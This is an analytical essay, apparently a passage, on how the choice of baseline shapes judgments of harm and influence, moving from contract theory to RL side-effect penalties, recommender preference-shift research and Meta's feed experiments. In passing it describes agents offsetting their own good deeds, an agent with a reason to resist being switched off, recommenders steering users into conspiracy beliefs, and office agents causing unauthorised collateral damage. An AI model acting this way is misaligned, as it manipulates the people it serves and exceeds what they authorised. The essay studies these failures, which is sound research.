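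A baseline that includes no rights can also count too much as coercion. In 1923 the lawyer Robert Hale argued that private property is coercive because the state helps owners exclude everyone else. In *Are Markets Coercive?*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski replies that Hale's reasoning applies equally to people's rights over their own bodies. Someone who refuses to donate a kidney would then be coercing the dying patient who needs it.

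### Bargaining from the present distribution

Social contract theorists face a similar choice. They ask what rules people would agree to live by, so they need to specify where people stand if they fail to agree, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism calls the "no agreement position". The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), starts from the distribution that people have reached without any agreement, through production, theft, conquest and defence. Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), rejects that starting point and first removes whatever people gained by making others worse off.

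A made-up example shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose a master and a slave would each produce 20 a year if they had nothing to do with each other. Under slavery, the master gets 35 after paying for guards, and the slave gets 5. If they cooperated freely, they could produce 60 together, and they would split any gain over the starting point equally.

| Starting point | Master before | Slave before | Master after | Slave after |
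|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery as it stands | 35 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| No dealings with each other | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

If bargaining starts from slavery, both sides gain 10, so both have a reason to sign. But the former slave ends up with 15, less than if they had never met the master. Buchanan saw that such deals were possible, and wrote that the weak might agree to work for the strong for a little more than bare subsistence.

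Buchanan started from the existing distribution, without claiming it is fair, partly because real people can't start from anywhere else. He also distrusted outside judges. If no observer has the authority to say what a just distribution would be, the only good evidence that a change is an improvement is that everyone affected agrees to it, and they will compare it with what they have now. Finally, he thought an agreement has to stay fairly close to what the parties could get if it collapsed, because otherwise whoever would do better in a renewed conflict will want to renegotiate. In the example, the master gets 30 under the terms in the second row and 35 under slavery, so a selfish master would refuse those terms.

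Gauthier argues that Buchanan's agreement is the one that would collapse, and illustrates why with a story about masters and slaves. The masters realise that coercion uses up their resources as well as causing the slaves pain. Both sides would gain if the masters gave up their whips and the slaves kept serving willingly, so they agree to this. Once the masters have given up their power, the former slaves stop serving, because they had a reason to accept those terms only while the masters could coerce them. Likewise, in the numerical example, once the guards are gone the former slave can leave and produce 20 alone instead of staying for 15.

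Gauthier therefore requires the starting point to satisfy a "proviso", adapted from John Locke by way of Nozick, which rules out bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's reason: "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Lehning also points out that for Buchanan people acquire rights through the contract, while for Gauthier they already have rights when they start bargaining.

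Who is right about stability depends on whether the masters can take their power back. If they can rearm, the former slave's real alternative to 15 is 5, and the agreement may last a long time. If they can't, it will probably break down as Gauthier describes.

Buchanan's reasons have less force for measuring influence, though, because they concern which agreements people will accept and keep. A person can grant all of them and still ask what the master did to the slave. The agreement benefits everyone compared with slavery, but it still leaves the former slave 5 worse off than if the two had had no dealings.

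Gauthier's comparison gets harder to make as the influence gets older. It depends on how people would have fared without one another, and for someone born into slavery there may be no answer to that, because without slavery their parents might never have met. An entitlement baseline avoids this problem because a person born into slavery is owed freedom now, whether or not anyone can describe the life they would otherwise have led.

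### Harm relative to a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the comparison into a formula. They begin with a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not performed it. They then replace "not performed it" with a default action, written ā. If an agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

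U is how good an outcome is for the affected person, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. Each term is the amount by which the person would have been better off under y*, or zero if they would have been no better off, multiplied by the probability of y* given what actually happened. The benefit has the same form with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default.

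They separate harm from benefit because treatments with the same average outcome can cause different amounts of harm. In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without it. The formula therefore accounts for doctors' preference for treatment 1.

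Suppose a hospital has given everyone treatment 2 for decades and uses its existing practice as the default. Giving treatment 2 is then both the action and the default, so the harm is zero for every patient, including those the treatment kills.

Switching to treatment 1 now counts as harmful. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and if the effects of the two treatments are independent, 80% of those patients would have survived treatment 2. The expected harm of switching is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. (The expected benefit is also 0.16, since survival is the same overall.)

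The choice of default affects what agents do, because Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise utility minus a penalty for harm, U − λh, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. Any positive λ leads the hospital to choose treatment 1 if the default is no treatment, but to keep using the drug that kills people if the default is "as before". In the second case, a higher λ makes the hospital more reluctant to stop.

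"As before" is sometimes a sensible default. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 in the stock market and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply the stake by up to twenty, cancel the investment, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. Richens and colleagues measure harm against leaving the investment alone. An assistant that cares only about average returns multiplies the stake by twenty, which would turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant that only dislikes variation in returns never chooses the $10 trade and may cancel the investment, because it doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses Alice would have suffered anyway. A harm-averse assistant has no such reason to avoid the trade, because the trade never leaves Alice worse off than the default.

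The existing investment makes a good default because Alice chose it. Suppose instead a previous assistant had multiplied the investment by twenty without asking her. If the new assistant used that larger investment as its default, leaving it in place would count as harmless, and reducing it to what Alice wanted would count as harm whenever the market went up.

### Harm relative to a default utility

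Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, d, in place of a default action. Leaving aside their technical definition of causation, an action that leads to outcome o harms someone if

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′)

where o′ is the outcome that some alternative action would have led to, and the choice of action is what caused o instead of o′. The person has to end up below the default, and the agent has to be responsible for their not doing better.

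The default is meant to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin would have been better off with the gift, but few people would say Batman harmed him. When d is set at Robin's life without the clubs, the first condition is not met.

Both definitions can be applied to Nozick's slave case. Suppose the slave's utility for the day is −10 with a beating, −4 with the unpleasant task and no beating, and 0 with neither. The owner can beat the slave as usual, make the slave do the task instead, or do neither.

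| Default | Owner beats the slave | Slave does the task instead |
|---|---|---|
| Default action: beat as before | harm 0 | harm 0, benefit 6 |
| Default action: refrain | harm 10 | harm 4 |
| Default utility: −10, as before | no harm | no harm |
| Default utility: 0 | harm | harm |

The offer and the threat are both in the second column. With "as before" as the default action, the owner confers a benefit of 6 by extracting unpaid work. With refraining as the default, the same conduct is a harm of 4. (If the slave is owed freedom, and not just a day without a beating, the proper default is higher still.)

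Both versions of "as before" exempt the beatings, but the default action is a prior-policy baseline and the default utility is a status-quo baseline. They give different results if the slave falls ill and the usual beating now means a utility of −14. Harm relative to the default action is still zero, because the owner is doing what the owner has always done. But the beating now counts as harm relative to the default utility, because −14 is below the default of −10 and refraining would have been better for the slave. With a default utility, an old practice can therefore count as harmful when it gets worse, but not for having been bad to begin with.

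None of these researchers gives a general method for choosing the default. The standard of care that Richens and colleagues suggest for negligence cases shows how easily an entitlement baseline can turn back into a prior-policy one. If a patient is owed standard care, and we find out what standard care is by looking at what doctors generally do, then a harmful treatment that every doctor has prescribed for decades is part of what patients are owed. To prevent this, someone has to say what doctors ought to do without relying on what they have been doing. (Researchers in reinforcement learning have often tried inaction as a default instead, which has problems of its own.)

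### Individual sovereignty as the default

Chris Lakin, who has compiled research on boundaries in AI safety, proposes a general answer to the question that Richens and colleagues leave open. Lakin's premise is that it is unworkable to rely on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to. In Lakin's example, Alice can't control Bob's actions, so by default she should mind her own business. Lakin calls this individual sovereignty, and adds a limited number of agreements people have made with one another.

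The proposal handles some ordinary cases well. A mule farmer who fails to save a stranger from a heart attack hasn't harmed the stranger, but a doctor who fails to treat a patient may have, because the doctor agreed to provide care. It also gives the right answer about kidneys, since donors have the right to control their own bodies.

The main attraction of this baseline here is that it doesn't depend on history. The slave's body belongs to the slave, so a beating crosses a boundary however many times the owner has beaten the slave before. Nobody has to work out how the slave would have lived without the owner.

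But Lakin's premise can't support this if it is only a factual claim about control. That claim is least true of slaves, since owners control much of what they do, and slave societies lasted for centuries by relying on force. The formal tools for describing boundaries don't help either, because they measure how much influence crosses a boundary, and a high reading could mean either that someone has violated the boundary or that we drew it in the wrong place. To condemn the owner by appeal to sovereignty, we have to treat it as a claim about what the slave is entitled to control. Sovereignty is then a moralised baseline like Wertheimer's, and it needs the same kind of argument about rights.

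Things outside people's bodies are harder to assign. Zimmerman describes someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price. The buyer controls the penicillin and the patient controls their own body, so by Lakin's default this looks like an ordinary offer. Zimmerman is inclined to call it coercion, because the buyer has prevented the patient from getting penicillin on better terms. Sovereignty also doesn't settle the case of the stolen car until we know who owns the car, which depends on who bought or stole it years ago. Lakin's proposal removes this history from the baseline, but we still need it to decide what belongs to whom.

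Agreements raise a similar problem. Some places have laws that require bystanders to help people in danger, and Lakin treats these as agreements that people accept by living there. If living somewhere counts as agreeing to its laws, we need to explain why a slave hasn't agreed to slave law. An obvious reason is that the slave isn't free to leave, but many people who could legally leave a country have nowhere else to go.

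For a social media feed, individual sovereignty supports two different defaults. The company controls its servers and the user decides whether to open the app, so perhaps the ranking crosses no boundary. Or perhaps users are entitled to control their own beliefs and desires, and the company needs their agreement before it ranks posts in a way that changes them. The company could reply that users agreed when they accepted its terms of service and have continued to agree by using the app. If continued use counts as agreement, any ranking that users tolerate for long enough becomes part of the default.

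## Penalties on side effects and on changes in users' preferences

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its designers decide what earns reward, and they can't think of everything. A robot that earns points for carrying a box across a room may walk straight through a vase, because nobody thought to mention vases. A general penalty for changing the world could spare designers from listing everything that might break. At each step, the agent then receives

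reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world is from a baseline state and β sets how much that matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several choices of baseline and of d in small simulated worlds. With a badly chosen baseline, their agents behaved worse than an agent with no penalty at all.

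### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

The simplest status-quo baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent first found it. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which it can do without touching the dish. But the customer eating the sushi is an irreversible change, and the penalty applies whether or not the agent caused it. With two of the three measures of d, agents therefore took the sushi off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

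The inaction baseline, a never-deployed baseline for the agent, is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Once it does, the vase is intact in the real world but broken in the baseline world, and the agent is penalized for that difference at every later step. The best plan is then to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. This behavior, called offsetting, appeared with five of the eight versions of d that Krakovna and colleagues tried. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

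Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, removed the incentive by moving the baseline forward. Their stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and leaves in place everything the agent has already done. It is a stop-now baseline that starts afresh at every step. The agent pays once for rescuing the vase. At the next step the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by smashing it. Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

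penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and Q_i is how well the agent could still pursue the i-th of a set of other goals. If the agent does nothing, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero. Breaking expensive equipment affects many goals, so the penalty is large. The goals can be random, and in one test five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

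In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, every version of d passed both the sushi test and the vase test with a stepwise baseline.

### What drops out when the baseline moves

When the baseline moves, the penalty no longer counts past effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact after that step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch such delayed effects, they compare two forecasts, one in which the agent acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from now on. The penalty for the breakage then applies when the agent puts the vase on the belt.

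A stepwise baseline with forecasts penalizes an agent only once for an effect, whatever the agent does next. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it, even though we want it to offset the effect of opening it.

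For the feed in the worked example, stepwise inaction counts some of the influence that a prior-policy baseline leaves out. It still counts each week's nudge as 0.02, even in the tenth year. But it never counts the 0.20 that earlier nudges have added, and it would penalize a company for trying to bring the user back to 0.30 faster than they would drift there by themselves.

This matters more when effects are permanent. Suppose that each push permanently raises a user's share by 0.005, that the agent gains 0.012 from each push, and that β is 1. With a stepwise baseline, each push is penalized once, by 0.005. This is less than the gain, so the agent pushes every week, and the penalty does not limit the total change, which reaches 0.26 after a year. With an inaction baseline, the whole displacement is penalized again every week, so a push in the first week incurs a total penalty of 0.005 × 52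 = 0.26, which exceeds the gain. The agent pushes only in the last two weeks of the year and moves the user by 0.01.

An inaction baseline that reaches far back has its own drawback. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. They think a compromise may be desirable, in which the agent compares itself with inaction over a limited period. A robot would then close the door it opened this morning but leave alone whatever it changed years ago. This is sensible for the robot, but if the same rule were applied to a company's feed, the feed's influence would become exempt once it was older than the chosen period.

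Krakovna and others later suggested keeping the original inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, for instance while the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that follows from completing the task. They add that many tasks have no point at which they are complete, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that nobody has solved offsetting and that the field needs a new baseline.

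### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of this assumes that inaction is harmless, which Lindner and colleagues dispute. If the agent is driving on a highway, doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Using the starting state as the baseline doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver, because the car was already moving. When the baseline is a disaster, the agent can do any amount of lesser damage without penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent driving on a winding road isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway.

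"Keep following the road" would be a better baseline for a car, but it is hard to define something like this for every task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy for each task, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. Where someone is already doing the job, an obvious baseline is to carry on as before. This is probably the best argument for a prior-policy baseline in engineering, but it depends on evidence that the existing policy is safe. Years of driving without a crash are good evidence of safety, but running a feed for years without losing users is little evidence of how the feed has affected them.

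Turner and colleagues observe that a starting-state baseline assumes the initial state is already arranged in people's favour, while an inaction baseline assumes the same of the processes already under way. Lindner and colleagues give the usual justification, which is that people have already organised their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is likely to make things worse. This is reasonable for a living room, but much less so for people's preferences if earlier software helped to shape them.

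### Safe shifts in a simulated feed

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to recommenders, with users' preferences in place of vases. They don't try to define which changes in preferences are bad. They name some "safe shifts", which are ways of changing that they somewhat trust, and flag any recommender whose users change very differently. The distance between the two is

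D = Σ E[ value(x, u) − value(x, u_safe) ]

where x is the item the user chooses at each step, u is the user's preferences by then, and u_safe is the preferences the same user would have had under the safe shift. The sum runs over all the steps. D is large when people enjoy what they are choosing now but would not have enjoyed it had they changed in the trusted way.

In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item is worth most to a user when the two directions match. If we treat both as arrows of length one, the value is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a recommender moves a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, and the user now chooses items at 270°. Each item is worth 1 under the new preferences and cos 140° ≈ −0.77 under the original ones, so each choice adds about 1.77 to D.

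Carroll and colleagues try both of their anchors as u_safe. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude proposal. The second is the preferences the user would develop under a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally they would use the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and choose freely, but nobody has data on such a person, and a random recommender at least doesn't steer anyone.

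All the simulated users began near 130°. Carroll and colleagues trained some recommenders with reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement, and others to maximise only immediate engagement. For the penalised versions, they added two terms to the objective, namely the value of the chosen items to the user's initial preferences and their value to the preferences the user would have had under the random recommender. All three terms had equal weight. The averages over 1,000 simulated users were:

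| Recommender | Engagement | Value to initial preferences | Value to preferences under random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had negative value under their earlier preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 and the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

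The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise in the sum shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

These figures also assume that the company knows exactly how its users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues instead estimated the sum using a model of users learned from past choices, the penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the unpenalised one looked better than it was. For the two recommenders trained on this learned model, the true gap in the sum was about 12.2 and the estimated gap about 8.0. An auditor with a fixed tolerance might therefore pass a recommender that should fail.

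### When an earlier recommender set the starting point

Now suppose the users aren't new. Their preferences were at 130° before they saw a feed, and an earlier recommender moved them to 270°. A new recommender that takes over would use 270° as their "initial" preferences. Carroll and colleagues didn't simulate this case, but the result follows from their definitions.

A penalty on distance from initial preferences now discourages undoing the earlier recommender's influence. A recommender that keeps the user at 270° has a distance of zero, while one that lets the user return to 130° adds 1.77 to D with every item the user chooses there. The earlier recommender would have added the same amount by moving the user away from 130°.

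The random recommender can do better, because it works as a stop-now baseline. If users drift back to 130° when nobody is steering them, the penalty for keeping them at 270° is 1.77 per item, and letting them drift back is not penalized. If the change has become permanent, they stay at 270° under the random recommender too, so there is no penalty for keeping them there. Experiments on real feeds could show which case is closer to the truth.

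Even if users do drift all the way back, the combined objective doesn't tell the new recommender to let them go. With equal weights, and ignoring the time it takes for preferences to move, each item scores as follows:

| Where the recommender keeps the user | Engagement | Value to initial preferences (270°) | Value to preferences under random recommender (130°) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270° | 1 | 1 | −0.77 | 1.23 |
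| 200° | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.68 |
| 130° | 1 | −0.77 | 1 | 1.23 |

Keeping users' preferences where the old recommender put them scores the same as letting them return, and holding them halfway between the two scores best. If the company had measured initial preferences before the first recommender arrived, both references would be at 130°, and letting users stay there would score 3 per item.

Carroll and colleagues warn that their method may be too strict, since no list of safe shifts will cover every harmless change. It can also be too lenient with users who have already used another feed, as most people joining a new one have.

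### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues approached the problem more generally. The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward function that scores what happens. In their dynamic-reward version, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ and therefore how the person scores those same actions.

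In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary outlook or keeps it. When Bob has his ordinary outlook, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while as a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing.

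A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each moment, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because ordinary Bob hates it, but every later one scores +100, so the total is positive from the third step. This looks like manipulation, and an obvious remedy is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start.

That works if Bob starts out ordinary, since the system then leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a believer, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest by chance, the system would convert him back against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because while he is still a believer he will say that he wants to stay one. A therapy chatbot that learned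 from what a patient currently approves of could go wrong in the same way, by encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the system with a policy of always doing nothing. A policy influences Bob if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

The two sides are probability distributions over the whole course of Bob's cognitive states. If Bob is already a believer, he recovers under inaction but not if the system carries on. The two sides therefore differ, and carrying on counts as influence no matter how long the system has been doing it.

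If we put the system's prior policy in place of inaction, the definition becomes

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | prior policy)

If a system behaves as it did before, the two distributions being compared are identical, so its behaviour can never count as influence, whatever it does to Bob, while a change in behaviour that let him recover would count.

The substitution also affects how we judge objectives. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence people if all its optimal policies influence them. When Bob is a believer, maximising his satisfaction at each moment means continuing as before, so this objective creates such an incentive by their definition, but not if the prior policy is the baseline.

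An inaction baseline can also miss influence. If Bob couldn't recover, the comparison would have to begin before his conversion to show any. The same formula can express a baseline where the agent stops now or one where it was never deployed, depending on which moment we call step 0.

The definition also doesn't determine whether influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. For instance, the story could involve daily messages from a recovery programme instead of conspiracy theories. A heavy drinker might resent the messages at first and be grateful for them once sober. The numbers could be identical, but most people would want the programme to continue.

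### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean for an AI system to serve someone whose preferences change. The table applies each notion to Bob. They discuss several of these results, and the others follow from their definitions.

| Notion | Which preferences count | Bob starts out ordinary | Bob starts out a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
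| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Convert him | Carry on |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Convert him | Carry on |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leave him alone | Carry on |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had under inaction | Leave him alone | Stop after one more step |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, provided they develop as they would under inaction | Leave him alone | Stop |
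| Myopic reward | Those he has now, with the future ignored | Leave him alone | Carry on |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | All those he could have | Leave him alone | Stop |

A system that optimized initial reward or myopic reward would never turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he already was one, it would keep him that way. A designer who tested these objectives only on people who weren't already conspiracy theorists would conclude that they were safe.

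Carroll and colleagues find that all eight have serious flaws. Some lead to influence that people wouldn't want, and others are so restrictive that in many settings the only policy they allow is to do nothing. Stopping is right for Bob, but a tutor or therapist who had to leave people as they would have been anyway would be useless.

ParetoUD is meant to allow influence that is clearly good. It accepts a policy only if the person would like it at least as much as inaction under every set of preferences they could have. Among the acceptable policies, it selects one that can't be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, and that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in realistic cases.

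This rule resembles Buchanan's requirement that everyone affected must agree to a change, except that the parties are the different people Bob might become. Because both rules require unanimity, they protect whatever policy is the baseline. If the baseline is inaction, ordinary Bob vetoes showing him the conspiracy theories. But if the baseline is a prior policy of always showing them, the Bob who believes them vetoes any attempt to stop, so continuing to show them is the only policy that passes.

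### Baselines in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because, as Turner and colleagues originally argued, it doesn't penalise one action several times and doesn't penalise doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also uses their penalty, but replaces doing nothing with a designated baseline action. This helps with the moving car, since the baseline can be something safer than letting go of the wheel, but somebody has to choose that action.

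*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts from each action's outcome a penalty for how often the action does harm relative to a reference action. The designer can fix the reference action in advance or take it from a baseline policy. Using current practice as the baseline policy would exempt current practice, as it did for the hospital that gave everyone treatment 2.

An entitlement baseline depends on what the user has authorised instead of on a forecast. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses one in SABench, its benchmark for language-model agents that do office work with software tools. SABench counts a side effect as collateral damage if it goes beyond what the user authorised. Across 201 tasks and 11 leading models, the agents caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest when the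 request was ambiguous, but tasks with hidden traps and no ambiguity still averaged 8.4%.

Under this standard, an agent that has deleted the wrong files every week for a year isn't excused for doing it again. The standard works for office tasks because the user's request sets limits, but people rarely tell a feed how much it may change their preferences.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh measure how far a user's preferences drift from what they call innate preferences, and assume that users can return to these by consuming less of what the platform recommends. If so, the baseline can still be recovered after years of influence, but it is little more than the user's initial preferences if the platform can only observe preferences that other platforms have already shaped.

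Kanwal and Tran combine three constraints. They limit how far a system may move people from a baseline policy, require that people don't reject what has happened when they look back from their final preferences, and require that errors in the factual beliefs behind those preferences aren't expected to grow from one moment to the next. A system that has long kept Bob a believer can meet all three. If the baseline policy is its existing one, it hasn't moved him at all. He approves when he looks back, and his errors are no worse than they were yesterday. The rule about errors has a tolerance of zero, so it stops false beliefs from building up gradually, but it doesn't require the system to correct the ones Bob already has. Kanwal and Tran do say that a system may help with that where there is reliable evidence.

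Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied what happens when this goes on for many rounds. Developers train language models on people's stated preferences and beliefs, people then talk to the models, and developers collect their preferences again as if the models had played no part in forming them. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical version, a group of users and one model are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Users treat the model's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

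(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how far the model trusts each user and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the model. A value of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. With 100 users, it is enough for both numbers to be a little above 0.1. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. Qiu and colleagues caution that the condition won't automatically hold for very large groups, because people tend to trust each source less as groups grow.

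They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on contested topics, such as the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The simulated people consulted an authority whose only information was what they had said. They were initially split into two camps on Ginsburg, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them held the same view. Since a language model played every part, the result is stronger evidence that the mechanism is possible than that it affects real people.

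Qiu and colleagues analysed real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower, although in some cases it widened over time. This test uses a prior-policy baseline because it compares users of a new version with users of the version before it. If the first GPT model had already narrowed what people wrote about, every later comparison would start from that narrower range.

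## Experiments that switch social media feed algorithms on and off

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, before and after the US presidential election, Meta worked with academics to show a random group of Facebook and Instagram users posts in reverse chronological order. A comparison group kept the usual algorithmic feed. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Users with the chronological feed were less active and saw a different mix of political content, but there was no detectable change in their political attitudes or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

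In a sister experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and similarly measured no effect on any of eight attitudes. The algorithms didn't seem to influence people's politics, although Talia Jomini Stroud, one of the project's lead researchers, called them "extremely influential in people's on-platform experiences" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

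### What switching off can show

The Meta experiment used a stop-now baseline. It compared users whose feeds were still ranked with users whose ranking stopped, after both groups had used the ranked feed for years. As in the worked example, stopping the ranking reveals its past influence only if that influence fades, and here it had at most three months to do so. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish a permanent effect of past ranking from no effect.

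In practice they had less. The surveys measured polarisation after about six weeks on average, and the experiment could detect effects of roughly 0.03 standard deviations or more. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. Even if ranked feeds had caused growth at that rate, and the growth never reversed, removing the ranking for six weeks would have prevented an increase of only about 0.003. That is a tenth of what the experiment could detect. (Ranked feeds can't have caused all of the growth, since much of it came before social media.)

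The experiment also changed individual users' feeds but left the rest of the platform as it was. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may affect attitudes indirectly, by changing what people choose to post. A user with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm rewards, so both groups are exposed to this indirect influence.

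The result is still useful to a legislator who wants to require chronological feeds and needs to know what would happen if platforms switched now. The experiment is good evidence that a few weeks of chronological feeds wouldn't make users noticeably less polarised, but it is much weaker evidence about what the ranking did to them before 2020.

### The usual feed changed during the experiment

The algorithmic feed also changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election. These "break-glass" measures temporarily made news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes, but they did say that a different ranking system might have given different results.

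The changes matter most for the study's misinformation finding. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which makes the algorithm look like a good filter. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November, and overlapped with the experiment.

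For a rough estimate, suppose the emergency measures lowered the untrustworthy share by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and nothing else changed. Without them, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The true figure is uncertain because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the exact dates of most of the changes aren't public. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election misinformation might have hidden part of the drop in untrustworthy content.

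According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers stood by their overall conclusions and replied that their results "were in comparison to the feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time". This is correct, but most readers wanted to know about the feed Facebook runs in ordinary years. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

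Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and an election is reason enough to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed only for the length of the study. A company controls the baseline in any experiment that compares something with its current policy.

### Switching on X's algorithm

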